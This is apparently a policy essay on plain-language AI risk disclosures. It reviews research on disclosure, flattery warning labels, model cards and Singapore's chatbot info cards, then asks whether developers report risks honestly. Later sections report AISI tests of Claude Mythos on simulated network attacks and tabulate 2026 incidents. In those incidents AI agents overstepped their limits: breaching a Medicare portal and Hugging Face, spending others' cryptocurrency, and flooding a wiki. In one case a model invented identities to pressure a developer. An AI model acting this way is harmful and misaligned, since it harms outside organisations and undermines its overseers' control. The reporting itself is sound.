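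For plain-language AI disclosures, accumulation (the number of disclosures people receive) is a harder problem than overload (the amount of information in each one). A developer can reduce overload by cutting 200 pages to four sentences, but those sentences would still arrive among the cookie banners, privacy policies and software update notices that people have learned to click away.

People also lack the background to use what they read. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure is most helpful to those who need it least, because educated people are better at finding and applying information. The people most likely to believe a chatbot's invented medical advice may be the least able to work out which parts to check.

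Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) argue in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* that lawmakers keep choosing disclosure because it looks cheap and easy. It requires almost no public money, and the cost seems to fall on the company that was withholding the information. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which requires lenders to disclose the cost of credit, by 92 votes to none. When a disclosure fails, lawmakers can conclude that it needs better wording. They may also consider the problem solved and never try a more effective rule. Ben-Shahar and Schneider urge policymakers to "bite the bullet" and work out which response would help.

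Most of this concerns people making choices for themselves, such as taking out a loan or agreeing to an operation, so it is a stronger objection to warnings about personal risks than to telling voters about public ones. It also doesn't show that safer design will work. The article deliberately proposes no general replacement, though it discusses expert advice, better default settings and bans on practices that too often end in disaster.

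### What disclosure does to companies

The best reply, Richard Craswell's *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2013), predates the book. Craswell, a law professor who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, agrees with "roughly 85%" of the article but thinks it never specifies what would count as success.

Craswell finds nine hurdles in the article's argument. Four of them face the consumer, who has to find the information, understand it, remember it and work out what it implies. Suppose half of all users clear each of these four hurdles, whether or not they clear the others. The share who clear all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. Even that small share of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users is about 54 million people. Whether the notice is worthwhile depends on what it costs, how much it helps those people and how many others it misleads. Craswell could not find any study in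 the article that weighed costs against benefits and found a net loss.

His main point is that disclosure can have two purposes. Static disclosure helps people choose among existing products, while dynamic disclosure gives companies a reason to improve their products. Dynamic disclosure works better when the information differs between companies. American cigarette packets carried the same health warning whatever the brand, and no company advertised it. Tar and nicotine levels differed between brands, so some companies advertised theirs, and some researchers found that the levels fell faster when the figures were easy to get. The figures may also have misled smokers into thinking that low-tar cigarettes were safe.

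Chatbot notices resemble the cigarette warning. One says "Gemini can make mistakes", but the same is true of ChatGPT, so the notice gives Google no incentive to make Gemini more accurate. If companies used the same test to measure how often their chatbots give false medical answers, Google could advertise a better result.

Disclosure may change how companies behave even when customers can't go elsewhere. From 1998, American water suppliers had to report violations of drinking-water standards to their customers each year. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) compared similar suppliers before and after the rule, using differences in what it required of suppliers by size. Small suppliers only had to provide a report on request, medium-sized suppliers had to publish it in a newspaper, and large suppliers had to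 mail it to customers. Disclosure reduced health-related violations by around 33%, and the effect lasted at least four years. Whether suppliers had to disclose violations mattered more than how they did it.

Nearly all these suppliers were local monopolies, so they had little fear of losing customers. The effect also didn't vary with customers' income or politics, which makes public pressure a less likely explanation. Baker and colleagues think collecting the figures probably taught suppliers something about their own operations, but had no data to test this. They also couldn't rule out that some suppliers took samples in ways that avoided detecting violations.

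The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* similarly argues that reporting duties can prompt a company to examine itself. The effect on AI developers might be uneven, because a company that already tests its models for 200-page system cards would learn little, while one that has never measured how often its agent leaks files would have to find out.

The water suppliers also had legal limits to meet, and their reports listed violations of those limits. So the study is evidence for using disclosure alongside safety standards, but it doesn't show that disclosure would have worked without them.

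Disclosure can fail to change companies too. Craswell describes how Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades, after which hospital admissions for food-borne illness may have fallen by as much as 20%. Later research on New York, San Diego and other cities found essentially no benefit. In San Diego, 99% of restaurants got an A, so the grades gave customers little basis for choosing. New York had poorly paid inspectors and complicated forms. Craswell points out that those inspectors would be just as bad at deciding which restaurants to close. Direct regulation needs good measurements as much as disclosure does, although the public doesn't have to read them.

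The book's critics disagree about what its evidence implies. Radin (2014), in *Less Than I Wanted To Know*, points out that people also misread the fine print companies write for their own benefit, and asks whether people would be left to fend for themselves if disclosure mandates were repealed. According to another essay in The Regulatory Review, disclosure does fail, but the fault lies with weak regulation, for which disclosure serves as a "fig leaf". Bubb would test each disclosure separately instead of presuming against all of them. That seems the most sensible conclusion from such mixed results.

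### A chatbot that flatters

Suppose a chatbot tends to praise whatever people show it, and it tells a user that her plan to leave her job and sell candles is brilliant. She starts talking to it every evening and sees less of her friends. The developer could warn her, change the chatbot or, if she is 15, keep her off it.

| Measure | Who must act | Main costs | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
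| Warning | The user, whenever praise sounds convincing | A little screen space and attention | People who miss it, forget it or like the praise |
| Design change | The developer, for every new model | Research and testing, and perhaps some loyal users | Flattery that tests miss, and attachment to an honest chatbot |
| Age limit | The developer, and users who must prove their age | Privacy, lost customers and lost help for teenagers | All adults, and children who get past the check |

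Warnings about chatbot flattery are weak because a user has to doubt the chatbot when it is telling her what she most wants to hear. Experiments can measure how many people manage this, but a lonely user may know that the chatbot flatters her and come back anyway.

The developer can fix the cause of the problem. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, a model trained on those ratings will learn to agree. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It withdrew the update within days and admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users didn't have to do anything to benefit from the withdrawal.

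A lasting fix for flattery is harder, because the developer has to separate flattery from kindness. Someone whose mother has just died doesn't want a critique of the eulogy. A model trained to score well on a flattery test might also find fault with good plans. Dependence is even harder to prevent, since people may come to depend on a chatbot because it is patient, honest and available at 3 a.m. The developer could stop it from urging people to stay when they say goodbye and have it suggest a break after several hours, but some people would still prefer it to their friends.

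Developers also have a commercial reason to choose the warning. Users who enjoy the praise may keep paying, so removing the praise could reduce the company's revenue, while adding a warning costs almost nothing.

An age limit makes the most sense for products that are much riskier for children than for adults, but it depends on telling the two groups apart. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, one million of them under 18, and an automated check catches 90% of the children but mistakes 5% of the adults for children. The check would block 900,000 children, including teenagers who used the chatbot for algebra, and 450,000 adults. One in three people blocked would be an adult, who might then have to upload a passport to get back in. Another 100,000 children would still be using the chatbot.

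When a chatbot can distort its users' judgment, a design change should come first, because it reaches every user and doesn't depend on that judgment. An age limit could also make sense for a companion app built to encourage attachment, but would be excessive for a homework helper. The warning should then cover the remaining risks. "It may agree with you too easily, so ask a person before a big decision" is more useful than a general notice about mistakes.

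### When a safer design isn't enough

Some risks can't be separated from what makes a model useful. If a developer removes a model's ability to find security flaws, a hospital's cybersecurity staff lose that tool along with criminals. The developer can instead keep the ability and restrict who can use it, but filters sometimes block honest users and let dishonest ones through.

A developer may also have a duty to tell people about a danger it has already removed. Suppose the candle seller quit her job because of the flattering version's praise, and the developer fixed the fault a week later. The fix would protect later users, but she still wouldn't know that the praise was worthless. Similarly, a carmaker that fixes a brake defect in next year's model still has to notify people who own this year's model.

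People may want to know about a risk even when knowing cannot protect them. Most would want a doctor to tell them about an incurable illness, because it is their life and they may want to spend their remaining time differently. People who live with an AI risk that neither they nor the developer can remove could reasonably ask for the same candour.

A company can both warn people about risks and make its products safer. The two conflict when it warns people about a fault that it could have fixed at reasonable cost. Ben-Shahar and Schneider give a legal example of how disclosure can displace other protection. American courts can refuse to enforce an oppressive contract term if the company hid it, but a company that disclosed the term in the required form can say that it hid nothing, even if the customer never read the term. A developer might similarly answer a complaint about its AI's flattery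 by pointing to its notice, although people can also sue over a product's defective design.

One safeguard would be to make developers report what they changed as well as what they are warning about. For the flattering chatbot, the developer would report how often it praised bad plans before the fix and how often it still does. A developer that had only added a notice would have no improvement to report.

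## Do plain-language warnings change what people understand and do?

When a developer warns a user that its agent may share her files without asking, she might notice the warning, understand it, or trust the agent less. The warning protects her clients only if she does something differently, such as keeping their records in a folder the agent can't open.

Each of these effects can happen without the next. A user can see a warning every day without knowing which files it concerns, or understand it and still connect her files because she is in a hurry. She can also rate the agent as less trustworthy on a survey and go on using it exactly as before, so lower trust does not always mean more caution. There is more evidence about trust than about behavior because trust can be measured with a questionnaire, while measuring behavior requires watching what people do.

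### Warnings on a flattering chatbot

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether labels protect people from a chatbot that always takes their side. The researchers preregistered the experiment, committing to their predictions and analysis in advance. The final sample was 2,610 people recruited online.

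Each participant picked a real conflict from their own life, such as having excluded someone or interfered in someone else's business. They discussed it over eight turns with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. The researchers assigned people at random to four groups, which differed only in the banner above the chat:

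- **Control:** no banner.
- **Basic notice:** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Flattery label:** a statement that the chatbot is AI, then "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- **Flattery and harm label:** the flattery label, plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said how right they thought they had been. They also rated whether they should apologize, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The researchers combined these three answers into a measure of willingness to repair the relationship.

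They reported the results as Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between two groups relative to how much individual answers vary:

d = (average with the label − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average. If it were 1.5 points on the study's 0-to-7 trust scale, a d of −0.17 would mean the label lowered trust by about a quarter of a point. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

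| Measure | Basic notice | Flattery label | Flattery and harm label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | no detectable effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | no detectable effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | no detectable effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | no detectable effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
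| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

None of the effects in the last two rows was statistically significant.

The basic notice may have failed because people missed it or, more likely, because they already knew they were talking to an AI. At least some people must have read the two explicit labels, since those labels changed the ratings. But the changes were small. A random person from a group with an explicit label would have lower moral trust than a random person from the control group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the label did nothing.

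The labels had even less effect on how people thought about their conflicts. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a label affects what people think of the chatbot, while flattery works by making people feel understood. No label reduced that feeling. People may also accept that a chatbot can flatter its users but doubt that it is flattering them.

The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its figures support. The researchers decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.15 was too small to matter, and that they would rule out a meaningful benefit only if the whole 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) was below that. The flattery and harm label met this test for willingness to repair the relationship. For participants' belief that they were in the right, the intervals for the explicit labels extended to −0.19 and −0.20, so a small benefit remains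 possible. The estimates of −0.08 and −0.09 are also close to the −0.11 for objectivity, which was statistically significant, but even on the most favourable reading the labels helped only a little.

The study measured intentions immediately after one conversation, so it can't show whether anyone later apologized. Every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, so the evidence that flattery makes people less willing to repair a conflict comes from earlier experiments. The labels also described the problem without any advice on what to do about it. Advising people to ask a friend who knows both sides might have worked better.

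Labels have had mixed results in other settings. According to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*, researchers concluded that labeling messages as AI-written was unlikely to make much difference to how persuasive they were. Ibrahim and colleagues, however, cite research in which fact-checkers' labels reduced people's belief in false content and their sharing of it. They attribute the difference to the fact that misinformation concerns the outside world, while flattery concerns the user's view of herself. Fact-checkers' labels are also more specific, since they identify a particular claim as false, whereas a banner over a chatbot leaves the reader to work out which sentences are flattery.

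### Asking people how warnings affect them

A warning might even make people trust what an AI says more. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, reports that some people took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information.

Todkar, a high school student, calls the study exploratory. The 52 participants, most of whom had a master's degree, read short paragraphs of advice on finance, medicine or AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer. Others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. Half also contained persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend". Participants gave 378 usable sets of ratings, about seven each.

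The results don't show that disclaimers increase trust. Average trust was high, at 3.94 out of 5, but Todkar reports it by subject and by whether persuasive phrases were present, and doesn't compare paragraphs with and without disclaimers. The comment about honesty is a good reason to run that comparison in a larger study.

Participants also rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.40 with the bold disclaimer and 3.12 with no disclaimer. People who report moderate influence from a disclaimer they never saw are probably poor judges of what influences them, so researchers shouldn't rely on this kind of question.

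Todkar found no statistically significant effect of where the disclaimer appeared, but the study was too small to show that placement doesn't matter. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, a study comparing two groups needs roughly this many people in each:

n = 16 ÷ d²

A study needs about 710 people per group to detect an effect of 0.15, and Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700. In Todkar's study, the difference between the bold disclaimer and no disclaimer was a d of about 0.22. Detecting that would take about 330 ratings per group, but Todkar had 86 and 99. This calculation is approximate because each person gave several ratings, but the shortfall is large.

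Kelley and colleagues instead asked which wording people like. They showed survey respondents four explanations of generative AI, like those a company might put in a blog post, and six shorter statements that might appear beside an answer. Respondents marked words they found helpful as positive and words they disliked as negative. In one explanation, the words "it can make mistakes" got 1.4 positive marks for every negative one. The advice to "always check and verify" what AI produces was more popular, with 3.9 positive marks for every negative one.

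Many respondents wanted to know more, including how to check an answer quickly and how often AI is wrong. One asked, "What categories are more reliable?" A developer could answer that with figures from its own tests, and the answer would be more useful than either statement Kelley and colleagues tested.

Liking a message is a poor measure of whether it works. People might like an instruction to verify results because it sounds sensible, then never verify anything. They might dislike a warning because it worries them, even though that worry could be why it works. Respondents also liked being told that AI is "constantly improving", and Kelley and colleagues recommend telling people this. That message could make users less careful, but the exercise did not test whether it does.

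Three of the five authors work at Google, which has an interest in replacing statements about errors with statements about progress. This doesn't make the results wrong. Ibrahim now works at Google DeepMind and two co-authors work at Microsoft, yet their paper concludes that warnings may offer "a false sense of protection" and that developers need to improve how models behave. But the Google connection is a reason to test the recommended wording independently, preferably in a study that records how often people check.

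### Short cards and long reports

The evidence is more encouraging when the aim is to help people understand a system. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) introduces a card that describes an AI system's purpose, risks, benefits and safeguards in plain terms, and compares it with a more detailed report on the same matters.

The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public chosen to match the US population by age, sex and race. Each person read the card for one imaginary supermarket system and the report for another. One system recognized customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. After reading each document, members of the public wrote an email either thanking the company or asking it to remove the system, and gave their reasons. The experts wrote to an ethics committee.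 Two of the researchers then graded the emails out of 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Group | Grade with report | Grade with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

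For members of the public, the difference in grades is an effect size (d) of about 0.9, more than five times the effect of the flattery labels on moral trust. The public scored higher with the card than the experts did with the report, though the two groups' tasks weren't identical.

The grading probably favoured the card somewhat. An email scored well if it covered several aspects of the system, such as its risks, data, benefits and mitigations, and the card has separate sections on these that a writer could work through in order. Some participants also found the card too simple for complex decisions. But the task is close to taking part in a public decision about AI, where people have to form a view and defend it with facts about the system. The study didn't test whether anyone would use a product more safely, so it supports a plain account for voters more than a warning for users.

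Bogucka and colleagues also summarize a study by Bracamonte and colleagues, who showed short and long model cards to people without technical training. Readers found the long version harder to understand, but the short one made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. Lower trust would be an improvement if people had been over-relying on the system, but we can't tell whether they were by measuring trust alone.

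Documentation can also change what people do in ways that have little to do with safety. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) describes an experiment on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards, averaging about 600 words, for 42 models that had little or no documentation. In the second of two batches, downloads rose significantly compared with similar models that didn't get a card. The experiment measured real behavior, but most of the people downloading models were not ordinary users, and they may have downloaded more because they understood the models' limits or just because the pages looked more professional.

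### Telling people that an AI is superhuman

Most of these studies concern an AI's faults, but Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure*, studied how people respond when they learn how capable a system is. They used StarCraft II, a strategy game in which an AI can give commands much faster than a human opponent. They told only some of the players that their opponent was a superhuman AI.

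Most of the data came from simulated players, whose responses Google's Gemini generated from written profiles. The researchers also ran a study with 32 people, who rated the AI from 1 to 5:

| Human players | Trust, not told | Trust, told | Fairness, not told | Fairness, told |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novice | 3.50 | 4.80 | 3.50 | 2.20 |
| Intermediate | 3.75 | 3.00 | 4.25 | 2.67 |
| Expert | 3.25 | 4.60 | 3.75 | 3.00 |

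Novices and experts trusted the AI more when they knew it was superhuman, but players at all three skill levels thought it less fair. Because some participants faced a human-level AI instead, each average comes from only about four people, and one person could have changed it considerably. The simulated players don't make up for the small sample, since they reported far more hostility in the AI's behavior than people did.

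Chua and colleagues also describe experienced players who decided the AI was unbeatable and tried to prolong the game rather than win, though it isn't always clear whether these players were people or simulations. A public account of what AI can do could have a similar effect if readers concluded that nothing could be done.

The result for trust suggests that disclosing a dangerous capability could lead people to trust a model too much. Someone who learns that a chatbot can break into computer networks might reasonably fear it more, but she might also assume that such a capable system must be right about her medicine. The notice may therefore need to say that the model still gets ordinary facts wrong.

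### Singapore's labels

Singapore's government has gone further than most in trying to give chatbot users plain safety information. In July 2024, its digital minister, Josephine Teo, described plans for labels that would explain how to use an AI app, its risks and how its developer had tested it. According to a report on Binance's website, the labels would be mandatory. By May 2026, the government was discussing the labels with technology companies. Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore in talks with tech firms about adding ‘nutrition labels’* (2026) called them a global first. Teo said the government might start with a voluntary framework.

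Teo launched the chatbot guidelines in July 2026 and compared the new "chatbot info card" to a medicine label (The Star, *AI chatbot providers urged to display ‘info cards’*, 2026). When a member of parliament later asked about mandatory labels for AI-generated content, the ministry still said the guidelines would "encourage" companies (MDDI).

The guidelines come from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* ask the company offering a chatbot, which may not be the one that built the model, to answer four questions:

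- What can the chatbot do, and what can't it do?
- How reliable and safe is it?
- What happens to users' data?
- How can users report a problem?

Each answer should contain at least one specific statement that users can act on, so "we take safety seriously" doesn't count. The company should show a safety statement and a link to the card when someone first uses the chatbot, and keep the card easy to find afterwards. IMDA recommends a secondary-school reading level and suggests checking it with the Flesch-Kincaid formula.

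This is a much better design than a line of small print. But companies choose most of what goes on the card and don't have to publish any scores, so users may not be able to compare two chatbots by their cards. The suggested risks are also almost all personal, such as bad health advice, emotional over-reliance and content unsuitable for children. IMDA doesn't list cyberattacks or weapons, and it notes that assistants that can act for a user may not fit neatly into its categories.

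IMDA interviewed local users to find out what they want to know, and it will monitor how companies implement the cards. Neither step measures whether a card changes what users understand or do. The agency could find out by asking a few companies to show the card to a randomly chosen half of their new users, then comparing how well the two groups understand the chatbot's limits and how often they check its answers.

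### Trans fat and terms of service

There is better evidence on the effects of disclosure in other fields. Since 2006, food labels in the United States have had to list the amount of trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that levels of trans fat in white American adults' blood fell by 58% between 2000 and 2009. Labeling wasn't the only cause, because New York City restricted trans fat in restaurants during the same period and trans fat got plenty of bad publicity. But many manufacturers changed their recipes, which protected people who never read the label.

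By contrast, few people read online terms of service carefully. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invented a social network and asked 543 students to join it. Its terms included giving up a first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed this. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

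Even if terms of service were cut to one page, they would still appear when people want to get past them and start using the product, and they would be hard to compare with a rival's. A trans fat label has one number in a standard place, so a shopper can compare products and choose a different one. Manufacturers can also lower the number. American rules let them print zero if a serving contains less than half a gram, which gave them a clear target and something to advertise. A company with fairer terms of service gains little if almost nobody reads them.

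For AI agents, the closest thing to a trans fat label might be the number of times an agent shares private files in 1,000 standard tasks. Developers would all need to use the same test, and they would probably learn to do well on it, just as some food makers could shrink the serving size until the amount of trans fat rounded down to zero. But if agents actually shared private files less often, every customer would be better protected.

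A dangerous capability is harder to describe on a label, and the label would have to influence voters or regulators instead of shoppers. The drinking-water reports could list violations of legal limits, but there is no legal limit on how good a model may be at hacking.

### Testing warnings about agents and dangerous capabilities

None of these experiments tested a warning about an agent that can act for its user, or a public description of a model that could help someone carry out an attack. These need different experiments because users can do something themselves about the agents they use.

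For agents, researchers could give people a realistic email account containing invented private files and ask them to do a week's work with an agent. They would assign people at random to one of four versions:

- no warning
- a notice that the agent can make mistakes
- a specific warning, when the user connects her files, that the agent may share them without asking, with advice on which folders to keep separate
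- no warning, but an agent that has no access to private folders unless the user grants it

The researchers could check logs to see whether people opened the warning, and use a short test to see whether they can apply it to a new situation, which measures understanding better than having them repeat it. The main result should be how many private files leaked. The researchers should also measure how much useful work people finished, because a warning that frightened everyone into turning off the agent would prevent leaks but also deprive people of its help. The study should last a full week because people who obey a warning at first may click past it a few days later.

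Such a study is affordable. Suppose 20% of people keep their private files separate without a warning, and a useful warning would raise that to 25%. Researchers would need about 1,100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the specific warning prevented nearly as many leaks as the restricted agent and let people get more done, that would be strong evidence for telling users directly. If the specific warning did no better than the general notice, developers should put their effort into the restricted agent.

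Studies of plain-language warnings about dangerous capabilities should test whether readers understand them, since a warning can worry people without informing them. Researchers could give some people an accurate account of a model that succeeded at a serious cyberattack in testing, and others an equally accurate account of a model that failed. Readers who understood should be more concerned about the first model. If both accounts raised concern equally, people would be reacting to the word "cyberattack" and not to the finding. A third group could read the system card's own summary, so that researchers can see how much the plain wording adds. All the participants would then choose between two policies, such as delaying a release or limiting who can use the model, and explain why. The researchers should also ask how far they trust the model's medical advice, in case news of its abilities makes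 them trust it too much.

Neither study would show whether a notice about hacking prompts some people to try it. To find out, a developer could show the notice to a randomly chosen group of users and compare how often they and users who didn't see it ask for help with an attack. Such requests may be very rare. If the notice doubled them from one user in a million to two, the developer would need about 24 million users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. ChatGPT has more than enough users for this, but university researchers could run the test only with OpenAI's help.

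## Can developers be relied on to describe their own risks?

A plain-language account of an AI model can only be as accurate as the information behind it, and most of that information comes from the developer. Some people think developers exaggerate how dangerous their models are, because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. Others think developers hide or delay bad news. A company could do both, since a frightening test result may attract customers, while news that its model was involved in a break-in at another company may bring a lawsuit.

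### Warnings as advertising

*Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat model releases and their accompanying documents as "advertising designed primarily to attract customers and investors". The post accepts that much of what developers report may be true, but calls for "significant skepticism". It criticises one write-up of Claude Mythos for mostly restating Anthropic's claims.

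A warning can be good advertising because the skill that makes a model dangerous is often the skill customers want. A model that can break into a network can also help the network's owner find its weak points. Investors may also take the warning as a sign that the company is ahead. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, makes this complaint about Anthropic in its newsletter *AISN #86*. Anthropic has warned that AI systems that build their own successors might make it harder for humans to keep control, yet it told investors that its faster development was "strengthening our leadership position".

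People have suspected AI developers of exaggerating their models' risks since at least 2019. In February of that year, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would misuse it, for example to produce fake news. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This suggests that the fear was exaggerated, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere, because a cautious company will sometimes hold back a model that turns out to be harmless. Most outsiders couldn't test the full model before its release, so they had to judge the warning mainly by their opinion of OpenAI.

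### Testing the claims about Mythos

Outsiders had much better evidence about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the company claimed the model was too powerful for general release. McCann (2026) writes in *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* that presenting the model as a step change in cybersecurity was enough on its own to bring Microsoft, Apple and AWS into Glasswing, Anthropic's cybersecurity project. Those companies employ experts who could judge the model for themselves, so they probably had other reasons to join, but the warning evidently didn't deter them. On the other hand, withholding a product from most customers costs sales, which is some evidence that Anthropic meant what it said.

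The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests that month and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025.

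These results confirm the central claim, that the model can carry out a long attack without a person guiding each step. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. But the simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. With only 10 attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

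Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, takes AISI's test as support for Anthropic's claim that Mythos is exceptionally good at finding security flaws. That goes a little further than the evidence, since AISI used practice targets and left real systems for later study. Willison also reports Drew Breunig's observation that the results improved as AISI spent more on computing. AISI expected Mythos Preview to do better still with a larger budget, so a statement that a model "can" or "can't" do something is incomplete unless it gives the budget.

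Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent AI critic, objected in May to the excitement about Mythos, but he was writing about a different test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had published a graph of the longest software tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a person needs. clawdbytes' *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) gives the figure for Mythos Preview as 16 hours. In *PLEASE DO NOT PANIC about the Mythos/METR graph* (2026), Marcus acknowledged progress but pointed out that the graph only requires a model to succeed half the time.

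That is a good objection if an employer wants to hand over a job without checking the result, but it is weaker for hacking, because an attacker may be able to try again. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker would succeed about 66% of the time within three attempts. His chances would be lower if his first failure alerted the defenders, which AISI's test did not account for.

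Marcus also argued that some of the improvement may come from conventional software tools added to the model, according to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, a machine-written summary. The source of the improvement matters for predicting how fast AI will improve, but an attack on a hospital does the same harm whichever part of the system made it possible.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah reports that it finished the first simulation in six of 10 attempts and the industrial one in three of 10. The rise from three to six on the first simulation could easily be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The industrial result is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that simulation before.

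AISI itself had underestimated how fast models were improving. In November 2025, it estimated that their cybersecurity abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a one-time jump.

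The main claim in Anthropic's announcement was therefore correct, and it would have been a mistake to dismiss it as advertising, even though the announcement was also good for business. AISI's tests don't settle whether the model was too dangerous to release, which depends partly on how well real networks are defended and on what attackers can already do with other models.

### When bad news comes out

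Developers' record on incidents is worse. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) covers many of the cases from 2026. The table combines it with dates from Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* for the Hugging Face incident, The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing* for Anthropic's January breach, Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) for the visa forms, and Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) for the cryptocurrency payment. A dash means these reports give no date.

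| Incident | Event | Developer learned of it | Public learned of it | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model breaches outside systems | January | August | September 9 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | July | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Google model breaches three companies | May | — | September 18 | Google, after The Wall Street Journal asked |
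| Anthropic model files 20 incomplete US visa applications | May and August | — | October | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agent breaches Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 24 | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI model spends someone else's cryptocurrency | June 26 | September | Mid-October | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | July 8–13 | July 20 | July 16 | Hugging Face |

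All of these happened while the companies were training or testing models. Outsiders also disclosed incidents first in some cases not in the table. Meta confirmed a breach in August after The Information reported it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that a group of researchers described roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki in September, and that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not told the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the posts for weeks. OpenAI had regarded them as a research finding because they did not affect anyone's security, as the Hugging Face attack did. That distinction is reasonable, but it let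 the company decide that the public didn't need to know.

Anthropic looks better in the table because it was the first to disclose each of its three cases. But the table can't show how often companies hide incidents, because it includes only those that became public. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

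By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, the latest from October 6. Forlini found that most were from May or June, and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later. On October 23, Anthropic published a review of a case from the summer in which Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software developer. AISI, which ran the test, had already made the case public, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported on August 4.

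A developer can also describe an incident in a way that makes its model sound impressive. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack "unprecedented" and said it involved state-of-the-art cyber capabilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. Associated Press reports that critics blame many of the incidents on the companies' own poor security. Both explanations can be true of the same attack, but a reader who hears only about the model's abilities may not ask why it could reach the internet.

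### Where the time went

The Medicare case has the most detailed public record, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it on November 23. The portal held statistics on health spending, and the agent entered it while researching that subject for an internal test. The delay had three parts:

- **55 days** from the breach until OpenAI had recorded it, by August 12
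- **29 days** until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10
- **14 days** until Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on September 24

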